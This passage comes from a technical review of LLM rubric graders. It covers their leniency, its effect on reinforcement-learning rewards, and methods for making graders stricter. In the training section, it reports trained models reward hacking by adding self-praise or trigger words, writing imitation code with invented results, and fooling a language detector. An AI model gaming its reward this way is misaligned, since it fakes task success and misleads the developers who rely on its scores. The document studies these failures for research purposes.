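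Many other studies provide no evidence about penalties because their rubrics contain none. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) requires every weight to be zero or more. ResearcherBench, a test of research agents that Rao and Callison-Burch also use, has weights from 1 to 3. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted 53,447 wrong acceptances, all of them from positive criteria. So the best-documented kind of leniency is giving credit for missing content, and much less is known about how often graders overlook faults.

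One obstacle is the amount of labelling required. Measuring a TPR near 50% to within ten points takes about 96 responses that contain the fault. If one penalty in ten is truly met, finding that many means labelling about 960 verdicts.

*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, may be an easier source of faults. Its penalties describe errors that particular models made on its 31 prompts, so each penalty comes with a response known to contain the fault. Running a grader on those pairs would measure its TPR directly, but measuring its TNR would also require responses without the faults.

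### Rewriting a penalty as a requirement

A rubric writer can avoid penalty criteria by changing "recommends another drug of the same class" (−8) to "avoids recommending another drug of the same class" (+8). With a perfect grader, the fault makes the same eight-point difference to the score under either version. *Beyond Fluency* argues for keeping penalties because positive criteria alone would reward the correct parts of an answer and ignore the harm done by the rest. This is a strong argument against dropping penalties without replacing them, but rewriting them still accounts for the harm because an answer with the fault doesn't get the credit.

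The rewrite does change which responses an acquiescent grader scores wrongly. On the original penalty, the acquiescent grader in the opening table took an average of 2.8 points from clean responses. If its preference for "yes" stays the same, it will instead give faulty responses an average of 2.8 undeserved points, as the lenient grader would. The two graders would then produce the same scores on every criterion.

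The empty-answer test also becomes less useful, because a blank response avoids recommending naproxen. "Met" is therefore the right verdict, and the response earns 8 points. The developer would have to work out the correct verdict for each criterion instead of expecting "not met" every time.

Rewording a penalty as a positive requirement also causes a problem when the penalty lists alternatives. Suppose a response loses 8 points if it recommends naproxen or suggests a higher dose of ibuprofen. The positive version must require the response to avoid both, so it has two parts. In the study of wrong acceptances, the most common error was accepting a response that satisfied only one part.

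Splitting the criterion would make each part easier to judge but would change the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines HealthBench Professional, points out that a response loses the full points of an either/or penalty if it has any one of the faults. If the writer splits the 8-point criterion into two 4-point penalties, a response with one fault loses only 4 points. If each part keeps the full 8 points, a response with one fault still loses 8, but a response with both loses 16.

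A grader may also keep the same verdict when the meaning of a criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using a small model, Mistral 7B, to reverse the criteria. The grader's verdict should have reversed too, but did so for only 16.8% of the responses written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a LLaMA model.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. If "recommends naproxen" becomes "advises against naproxen", a response that doesn't mention the drug meets neither criterion. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but that wouldn't remove this problem unless each pair covered every possible response. Even so, the results are a good reason to test both wordings on the same labelled responses before replacing a penalty, and to keep the wording with the higher J.

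## What happens when a lenient grader supplies the training reward

A lenient grader inflates benchmark scores, which a developer can correct afterwards. In training, the model learns from the grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The harm depends mainly on which responses the grader wrongly rewards.

Rubric training often uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares responses with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it in four steps:

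1. The model being trained writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. The grader scores each response.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

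### Leniency that cancels out and leniency that a model learns

Suppose a model writes four responses to the ibuprofen question, and none of them lists the signs of stomach bleeding, which are worth 7 points out of 25. Response C comes closest, with a warning to "watch for anything unusual". The table shows the scores from a correct grader, from one that credits all four responses with listing the signs, and from one that credits only the vague warning:

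| Response | Correct score | Advantage | All credited | Advantage | Only C credited | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop, other medicines, stomach lining | 0.72 | +1.29 | 1.00 | +1.29 | 0.72 | +0.89 |
| B: stop, stomach lining | 0.52 | +0.37 | 0.80 | +0.37 | 0.52 | +0.04 |
| C: stop, vague warning | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0.68 | +0.72 |
| D: stomach lining only | 0.12 | −1.47 | 0.40 | −1.47 | 0.12 | −1.64 |

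Crediting everyone raises each score and the average by 0.28, so the advantages don't change. Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, has no effect on this kind of training.

Crediting only the vague warning moves response C from below average to well above it. Training will now make vague warnings more common and will barely reinforce response B, which is better.

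Equal leniency still weakens training. If another response listed the signs properly, it would get the same 7 points as the rest. The criterion's effective weight would be zero, and training would not teach the model to list the signs. If the grader accepted everything, all the scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

Ties of this kind can be common when the whole reward is a single yes/no verdict. Suppose half of the responses are good and the grader has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, like the typical grader of programming feedback. It would accept all eight responses in about 29% of groups, while a perfect grader would give all eight the same verdict in less than 1% of groups. Rubrics with many criteria produce fewer exact ties.

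A grader may also accept unmet criteria at random. Rad and colleagues show that, with such a grader and a single yes/no reward, the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where J is the grader's discrimination and σ is the standard deviation of its verdicts. If J is above zero, the trained model still improves, but more slowly. In their mathematical analysis, it reaches the same final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the same factor but finds that the final result can be worse if training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

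Hou tested random errors by training a small model on school maths with 10% of the verdicts reversed. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that correct verdicts produced. Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation exactly cancels the noise's effect on the average signal. That would be true if every reward shrank by the same factor, but random reversals leave each verdict at 0 or 1. If half the answers are right, the formula from Rad and colleagues gives a 20% weaker signal. The small loss in Hou's runs therefore needs another explanation, such as the optimizer's rescaling.

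Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested leniency that a model can trigger. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The feature was either certain words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature, starting between training steps 68 and 478, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

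The model found a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good responses. Self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench, where the model's score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. These bonuses were large, since the researchers counted a response as successful if it scored above 0.5 without one. Natural leniency may be harder for a model to find.

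A model can't exploit leniency that depends on the prompt rather than the response. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak software tests passed some faulty programs, mostly on certain tasks. These programs didn't become more common during training in any of three model families. *Checking the Checkers* reports that such false passes raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2.

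### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

A real grader's leniency is partly random and partly tied to features of the response, so its effect has to be measured. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the six types of wrong acceptance described earlier. They first compared possible graders with a *reference panel* of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, taking the panel's majority vote as correct:

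| Grader | Medicine: false positives | Medicine: false negatives | Science: false positives | Science: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
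| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls these figures rates, but each grader's pair of figures and its agreement score add up to 100%, so the figures are shares of all criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B is clearly lenient. GPT-4o-mini is harder to classify in medicine. If more than about 60% of the criteria were unmet, it rejected a larger share of the met criteria than it accepted of the unmet ones. The untrained model seems to have met only about 30% of the criteria, so GPT-4o-mini was probably strict by error rate when training began.

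The researchers didn't train with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each on medicine and on science. Every 25 steps, they tested the model on 300 new prompts and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

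A new credit is a criterion that the training grader marked as unmet at the previous test but now marks as met. It counts as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it, so the rate is meant as a lower limit on the share of wrong credits.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

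By the end of training, most of the additional credit the weak grader gave in both subjects was undeserved. Versions of the trained model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

The exploitation rate can rise just because real progress slows, so a rise doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the grader. Suppose a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.85 checks 1,000 criteria that had no credit at the last test. If new responses meet 200 of them, the grader correctly credits 180 and wrongly credits 120 of the other 800, so the rate is 120 of 300 credits, or 40%. If new responses meet only 100, it correctly credits 90 and wrongly credits 135, and the rate is 60%, even though the grader's error rates haven't changed.

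The scores are better evidence, because credits that appear by chance should also disappear by chance and so wouldn't keep raising the total. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers graded with GPT-4.1, showed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak grader improved from about 0.23 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Each set-up was run only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

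The researchers found a warning sign of this decline that did not appear in the training score. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Some of the damage came from the rubric rather than from grading errors. Even when the strong grader had supplied the reward, judges who compared medical answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, so the model learned to write long answers that covered more but contained more errors. Overall quality in medicine fell further under the weak grader, by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.95 under the strong grader.

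### Cheap graders that train well

Plesner and colleagues reached a more reassuring result by training Qwen3 models with up to twelve graders, then scoring the trained models with three stronger ones. The table covers ten of the graders and the 8-billion-parameter model's results on HealthBench. The TNR column is an estimate, worked out here from each grader's precision and TPR on the assumption that 40% of the criteria were met:

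| Training grader | TPR | TNR (estimate) | F1 | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 70% | 82% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83% | 73% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 82% | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 92% | 66% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 80% | 55% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 79% | 0.81 | 0.37 |
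| LFM2 24B | 76% | 27% | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 65% | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| No training | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Agreement with the stronger graders did not reliably identify the best training grader. Grok 4.20 had one of the lowest F1 scores, but training with it produced the best model. Qwen3 235B wrongly accepted about a third of unmet criteria, yet the model trained with it did as well as the one trained with Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3 8B had almost the same error rates as Qwen3 235B, but training with it collapsed, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

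Across the medical, legal and financial tests, always using the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B gave results that were on average 1.0 point below those from the best grader. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy gave results that averaged 2.7 points below the best, with a 6.2-point gap on HealthBench. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so its 1.0-point gap is probably an underestimate.

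Training with very weak graders made models worse. LFM2 24B had a J close to zero, and the smallest model trained on its verdicts fell from 0.29 to 0.03 on HealthBench, and its responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Random verdicts shouldn't push a model steadily in one direction, so the grader's errors probably favoured shorter responses.

### How both results can hold

An inexpensive grader can be strong. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Plesner and colleagues didn't train with it. Their better inexpensive graders were much newer. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, was one of several graders whose rewards trained good models.

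The length of training also differed. Plesner and colleagues compared models after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench. Each step covered 120 prompts, close to the roughly 130 in the other study. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, HealthBench scores were still rising at step 100 and peaked at step 200, so a comparison at 100 steps would have missed the later decline.

The final scores are also less contradictory than the exploitation rates suggest. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader finished 3.9 points below the one trained with the strong grader, but it still scored higher than before training. Plesner and colleagues would have counted that as a moderate gap, and it is smaller than the largest gap in their averages. A model can still learn from a grader's correct verdicts even when the grader gives a lot of undeserved credit.

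Agreement scores are also measured on a fixed set of responses, while training changes the responses. For example, in Plesner and colleagues' financial tests, GPT-OSS-120B was 90% accurate as a grader, but the model trained with it scored 0.38, compared with 0.45 or 0.46 for models trained with six other graders. By the end of the GPT-OSS-120B run, 96% of responses were hitting the length limit, up from 9%.

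Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) saw the same habit in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, where five graders gave each response one overall rating. With a generous length limit, all five trained models beat the untrained one on HealthBench, scoring 0.296 to 0.339 against its 0.257. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, and 97% of its responses reached the limit. Long responses may meet more criteria, or they may mention enough related topics to get credit they don't deserve. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations, and Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

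### False positives and false negatives

Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Plesner and colleagues isolates the effect of leniency. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini made more errors of both kinds than GPT-OSS-120B, and the exploitation rate counts only wrong acceptances. Plesner and colleagues' graders differ in many ways. Among their 8-billion-parameter runs, the false positive rate accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores and the false negative rate for about 1%. They caution that these runs aren't independent, so this is only weak evidence that leniency matters more than strictness.

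Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did separate the two kinds of error, using arithmetic problems that a program could check exactly. Moderate random errors in either direction mostly slowed learning, and so did false negatives tied to a feature of the response, even when they were extreme. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector.

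False positives tied to a feature of the response did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 0.6% in that run, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Accepting responses with the word "Certainly" did less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.3%, because a model can begin with that word and still do the sum correctly.

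It makes sense that false positives do more damage than false negatives, because a model can earn the reward from a false positive without getting the answer right, while avoiding a false negative still requires a right answer. The starting error rate didn't predict the damage well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse models.

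Even random leniency can slow learning more than random strictness. Take two graders with a J of 0.6 and groups of eight responses. The lenient one accepts all good responses and 40% of bad ones, while the strict one accepts 60% of good responses and no bad ones. Applying GRPO's formula gives this average difference in advantage between good and bad responses:

| Share of good responses | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
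|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 1.12 |

Leniency hurts training more than strictness does when most responses are bad, as they often are early in training on hard tasks. Rad and colleagues' programming experiments fit this pattern. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, with J at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most grading errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. The 1.4-point difference between the two kinds of error is small enough that it could be chance.

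*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) suggests that an overly strict grader, which rejects too many well-supported citations, could lead a model to hedge or cite less. The study didn't train any models to check this.

These experiments used answers that were either right or wrong, and Egashira and colleagues list rubric rewards among the cases still to test. A direct test would be to make a lenient and a strict version of one rubric grader, both with the same J, and train a copy of the same model with each. The runs would need to continue well past 200 steps, because the damage under GPT-4o-mini appeared only after that point.

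## Ways to make a grader reject more, and what they cost

Correcting a benchmark score leaves the individual verdicts as they were. A developer who uses those verdicts to filter data or reward a model needs a grader that accepts fewer unmet criteria in the first place. Some changes only move the grader's threshold, so that it demands more evidence before it answers "met". It then rejects more unmet criteria, but also more met ones. Other changes improve its discrimination, so that it rejects more unmet criteria without losing met ones. The figures in this table are invented:

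| Grader | TPR | TNR | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 40% | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Stricter threshold | 76% | 76% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Very strict threshold | 40% | 95% | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Better discrimination | 95% | 76% | 0.71 | 2.4 |

The last column comes from signal-detection theory, which Dong and colleagues use to separate the two effects. In this theory, a grader has some amount of evidence for each criterion and answers "met" when that amount exceeds a threshold. If the evidence for met and unmet criteria follows two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

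$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(1-\text{TNR})$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The first three rows describe one grader at three thresholds. Its d′ stays the same, but J rises from 0.35 to 0.52 and then falls back. A higher J is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination if the threshold has also moved. In Jain and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a J of 0.37 and the typical grader 0.21, but both had a d′ of about 1.1, so Gemini's stricter threshold could explain the whole difference in J.

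The bell curves are an assumption, so comparing graders at many thresholds is safer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) shows that one grader can look more sensitive than another when both use their default settings, yet be worse at every matched threshold.

### Stricter instructions

Rewording the prompt is the easiest change, and it reliably moves the threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models labelled items safe or unsafe. Replacing strict wording with lenient wording changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes went in the expected direction. Verdicts on ambiguous items changed most often, but at least 30% of those on clear items changed too.

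Whether a stricter threshold improves accuracy depends on where the grader started. Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a strict one, which required explicit and complete satisfaction, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent wording. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points:

| Grader | Coding, strict | Coding, flexible | Research, strict | Research, flexible |
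|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

In coding, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B improved under the strict prompt and got worse under the flexible one, as overly lenient graders would. Kimi K2.6 got worse under both, so its default threshold was probably close to its best. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but their sample was small. They used a fifth of their benchmark, which would contain only about 29 unmet coding criteria, so seven changed verdicts could produce Qwen's gain.

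*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) shows more clearly how reducing wrong acceptances can increase wrong rejections. Ten models checked 600 answers to very hard questions against the correct answers, using prompts with three levels of detail. Average accuracy was 96.5%, or about 21 mistakes per grader. The most detailed prompt barely changed accuracy but cut the share of mistakes that were wrong acceptances from 81.3% to 52.4%. With 21 mistakes, that means about 11 wrong acceptances instead of 17, and 10 wrong rejections instead of 4. Reducing reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. When at least 90% of the set-ups agreed on a verdict, the study used that verdict as the reference label, so it can't detect mistakes that nearly all the graders shared.

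Worked examples in a prompt can also shift the threshold. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a lopsided set of example verdicts could make a grader accept more, but not less. Balancing the examples removed the inflation without extra calls. But agreement on individual items remained low, with a κ of 0.17 to 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main evidence comes from one lopsided set, which also covered different categories from the others.

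Strict wording makes a grader more lenient on penalty criteria, because a grader that requires each criterion to be explicitly and completely met will overlook more faults. A narrower instruction reduces this problem. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the prompt for checking whether quotations support medical claims tells the grader to choose the option that gives less credit, but only in "a true toss-up".

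### Cut-offs on the grader's probability

A numerical cut-off gives finer control than a prompt, which moves the threshold by an unpredictable amount. If the software returns the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", a developer can count a criterion as met only when that probability exceeds, say, 0.9 instead of 0.5. The developer can measure the TPR and TNR at every cut-off by running the grader on labelled responses.

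Some providers hide these probabilities but let users add a constant to the model's internal score for a chosen word. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this option to set a cut-off $t$. They add

$$b = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the score for "yes". The model then answers "yes" exactly when its original probability was at least $t$, provided it always picks the higher-scoring of two one-word answers. For a cut-off of 0.9, the constant is −2.2. If a provider doesn't offer this option either, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* recommends asking for a graded verdict and setting the pass mark oneself. A cut-off has little effect on a grader whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

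Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, fit a cut-off with a simple rule. They take 100 labelled questions, half with the answer "yes", and average the logarithm of the model's probability for each answer word. On new questions, they subtract these averages and choose the answer with the higher remainder. This puts the cut-off halfway between the model's average margin for "yes" on the two kinds of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy changed as follows:

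| Yes/no test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

The twelve models in the study were biased towards "no" on these tests, so the correction generally made them answer "yes" more often. It would make a grader stricter only if the grader were biased towards "yes".

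The correction also has to be refitted for each new dataset, model or prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, and 10% of transfers to another model or prompt.

Setting the cut-off at the average margin for "yes" in an unlabelled batch would be risky for rubrics, because that average depends on how many criteria are met. Suppose the margin averages 4 on met criteria and 1 on unmet ones. A balanced sample puts the cut-off at 2.5. A batch in which 85% of criteria are met puts it at 3.55, close enough to 4 that the grader would reject many met criteria.

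### Repeated verdicts, juries and vetoes

Developers often run a grader several times and take the majority verdict. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors the grader makes consistently. If a grader accepts a vague warning in 30% of runs, a majority of five runs will accept it only 16% of the time. If the grader accepts the warning in 70% of runs, the majority will accept it 84% of the time. Voting has no effect if the grader accepts the warning in every run. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

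Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates that errors within juries of Qwen3 models had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. In Sun and colleagues' tests of graders for computer-using agents, a majority vote of the top three beat the best single grader by about one point, at several times the cost. At least one grader in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but voting doesn't identify which one is right on a given run.

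A veto lowers the threshold for rejection by letting a minority of graders reject an item, instead of averaging their verdicts. Jain and colleagues rejected a programming comment if at least 4 of their 14 graders called it invalid. This gave a TPR of 95.5% and a TNR of 30.9%, compared with a TNR of 19.2% for a majority vote. The veto's d′ is about 1.2, barely above that of a typical single grader.

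The veto still rejects more valid comments than invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, it would reject 42 valid and 23 invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would reject 150 valid and 40 invalid. The veto also takes 14 calls per comment, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

### Evidence before the verdict

Requiring the grader to quote the response could improve discrimination. Before crediting "lists signs of stomach bleeding", the grader would have to copy the passage that lists them, and a program would check that the passage is in the response. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) changes any verdict without valid cited evidence to "unknown". In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the grader can only give passing verdicts, a program checks each quotation, and people handle everything else. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream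 Utility* (2026) requires a critique before the verdict, but this doesn't allow the same check, because a critique can credit a claim the response never made.

Requiring evidence makes a grader stricter only if the requirement applies to "met" verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) instead required a citation for each defect that a grader reported. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of real defects found fell by only 0.5 points. This was an improvement, but it made the grader reject less. Asking the grader to restate the material before judging it made the results worse.

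*FactReview* (2026) provides better evidence of improved discrimination. It tested a system that checks claims in scientific papers, comparing verdicts from programmed rules with verdicts from a language model on the same claims and evidence. With the rules, the system gave false support 6.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% with the model, and it detected more real issues (76.4% compared with 71.3%). This suggests that some graders find the right evidence and then apply the standard badly.

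The main drawback comes from checking quotations too literally. *TenetBench* (2026) searched the graded answers for the passages a grader had quoted in 1,343 verdicts, and only 62.3% matched exactly. Of the other 506, 288 differed only in formatting, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 weren't in the answer at all. An exact-match rule would discard about five genuine quotations for every invented one.

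A quotation may be accurate and still not satisfy the criterion. For example, a grader could quote "Watch for anything unusual" from the response and accept it as a list of symptoms. The quotation rule should help most with claims that the response never states, which made up 17.9% of the wrong acceptances in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### Splitting and repairing criteria

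In the same study, 36.0% of wrong acceptances involved a response that satisfied only part of a criterion. The obvious remedy is to split such criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the example of a criterion that requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and to say that he served two terms. The paper splits it into two criteria, one for each fact.

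Splitting compound criteria also changes how responses earn points. *Are We Grading Properly?* divided each compound criterion's points equally among its parts and regraded the same medical responses. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the affected conversations, because responses now earned partial credit. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same.

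The scoring program can keep the original meaning by awarding the points only if the grader accepts every part. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this conjunctive grouping. Suppose the grader judges each part independently with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 70%. It will reject 71.5% of responses that lack one of two parts but accept only 90% of responses that have both. With five parts, it will accept only 77% of complete responses, so a long list of parts needs a very high TPR on each one.

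Human labels are needed to tell whether a rewritten criterion is better. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that splitting criteria made models agree more often with one another. Han and Kim found that clarifying rubrics without human labels also increased agreement among graders, but did not increase their agreement with people.

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, wrote more detailed rubrics for spreadsheet tasks by studying attempted solutions. The same grader passed 42.6% of 312 wrong spreadsheets when it used plain rubrics written from the task alone, and 29.5% when it used the detailed ones. Of the 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's own checker accepted, it failed 2.6% with the plain rubrics and none with the detailed ones. Both error rates fell, so the detailed rubrics didn't just make the grader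 stricter. However, the system that wrote them could see how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original, which may explain much of the gain. Each rubric took an average of 575,000 tokens to build, though it can be reused.

### Training a stricter grader

Sun and colleagues trained a grader called OS-Shepherd to catch false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. Several strong models first judged a large collection of recorded runs. The researchers kept a run only if nearly all the models agreed and none of the strongest dissented, which left about 85% of the runs. They then trained two Qwen3.5 models in two stages:

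1. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce the agreed verdicts, along with a strong model's reasoning, from 96,600 examples balanced between successes and failures.
2. In reinforcement learning, they practised on false successes that the models from the first stage could already judge correctly in some attempts.

| Model | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures caught, all runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
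|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

On the full set, the smaller model caught 151 more failures after training and wrongly rejected 54 more successes. Its J rose from 0.59 to 0.73, but its d′ fell from about 2.5 to 2.2, and the larger model's d′ stayed at about 2.1. The 2.5 estimate is imprecise because the untrained model rejected only about five successes. Still, most of the improvement in J could come from a stricter threshold rather than better discrimination. On three other benchmarks, Sun and colleagues describe the result as a "relocated operating point", with balanced accuracy roughly unchanged. Giving the untrained model a stricter threshold and comparing it with the trained one would show how much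 of the improvement comes from the threshold alone.

Even if training mostly moved the threshold, it produced a cheap and balanced grader. A short reinforcement-learning run needs about 51,200 verdicts, which would cost around $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. The agreement filter can't remove mistakes that all the labelling models share, so the trained grader may have learned some of them.

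Reinforcement learning for other purposes can make a grader accept more. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the model MiMo-VL on edited charts. With reasoning turned off, the version trained with reinforcement learning accepted 79.1% of good charts, up from 60.1% before that training, and rejected 54.6% of bad ones, down from 73.8%. Its d′ stayed at about 0.9. With reasoning on, the two versions had similar error rates.

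### Choosing a threshold when the errors have different costs

The best threshold depends on what each error costs and how common met criteria are. Let π be the share of criteria that are truly met, $c_A$ the cost of a wrong acceptance and $c_R$ the cost of a wrong rejection. The average cost per 100 criteria is

$$100\,\big[(1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})\,c_A + \pi(1-\text{TPR})\,c_R\big]$$

A developer can label a sample of responses, measure TPR and TNR at several cut-offs, and choose the cut-off with the lowest penalty. The next table shows this choice for the invented grader from the opening table, assuming 60% of the criteria are met. The less serious error always has a penalty of 1.

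| Cut-off | TPR | TNR | Wrong acceptance costs 4 | Equal costs | Wrong rejection costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 40% | 99 | 27 | **36** |
| 0.7 | 90% | 54% | 80 | **24** | 42 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 76% | 53 | **24** | 67 |
| 0.97 | 55% | 90% | **43** | 31 | 112 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 60 | 60 | 240 |

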